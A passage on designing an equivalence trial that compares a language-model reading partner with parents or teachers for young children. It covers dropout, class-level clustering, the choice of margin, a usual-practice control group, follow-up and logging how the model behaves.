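Other practical matters push the number up. In the trial of rhythm exercises for children with ADHD, 19 of the 165 children, or 12%, did not finish. To end with 428 per group at that rate, researchers would have to start with about 485. If they assigned whole classes to a partner instead of individual children, they would need far more, because classmates share a teacher and tend to resemble each other. With 20 children in a class and 10% of the variation lying between classes:

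428 × (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 1,240 children per group, or 62 classes

A trial of reading at home avoids this by assigning each family separately.

The limit of 0.2 SD may be too generous. Dialogic reading with parents improves the words children understand by about 0.22 SD, so a machine that provided only a tenth of that gain could still be judged equal. A limit of 0.1 SD would be more convincing, but it would require about 1,700 children per group, four times as many.

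A trial could find equal results for the machine and the adults even if neither taught the children anything. It would therefore need a third group that carries on as usual, without a new reading programme, to show that the children learned something. With 430 children per group, about 1,290 would have to complete the trial. The adults should be parents or teachers who learn the same reading technique that the machine uses and can then respond in their own way.

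Such a trial should last at least as long as the successful programmes with adults, which ran for four to eight weeks, and test the children again some months later. It would also need enough children with weak language to analyse their results separately. Showing equality within 0.2 SD for them would take another 430 such children in each group.

By the time a study's results are published, the company that makes the model will probably have changed it. The results would be more useful if researchers recorded how often the model understood the child, how long it took to reply and how often it interrupted. If a later version understood 95% of answers instead of 70%, other researchers would know what had changed and could test whether children learned more from the new version.
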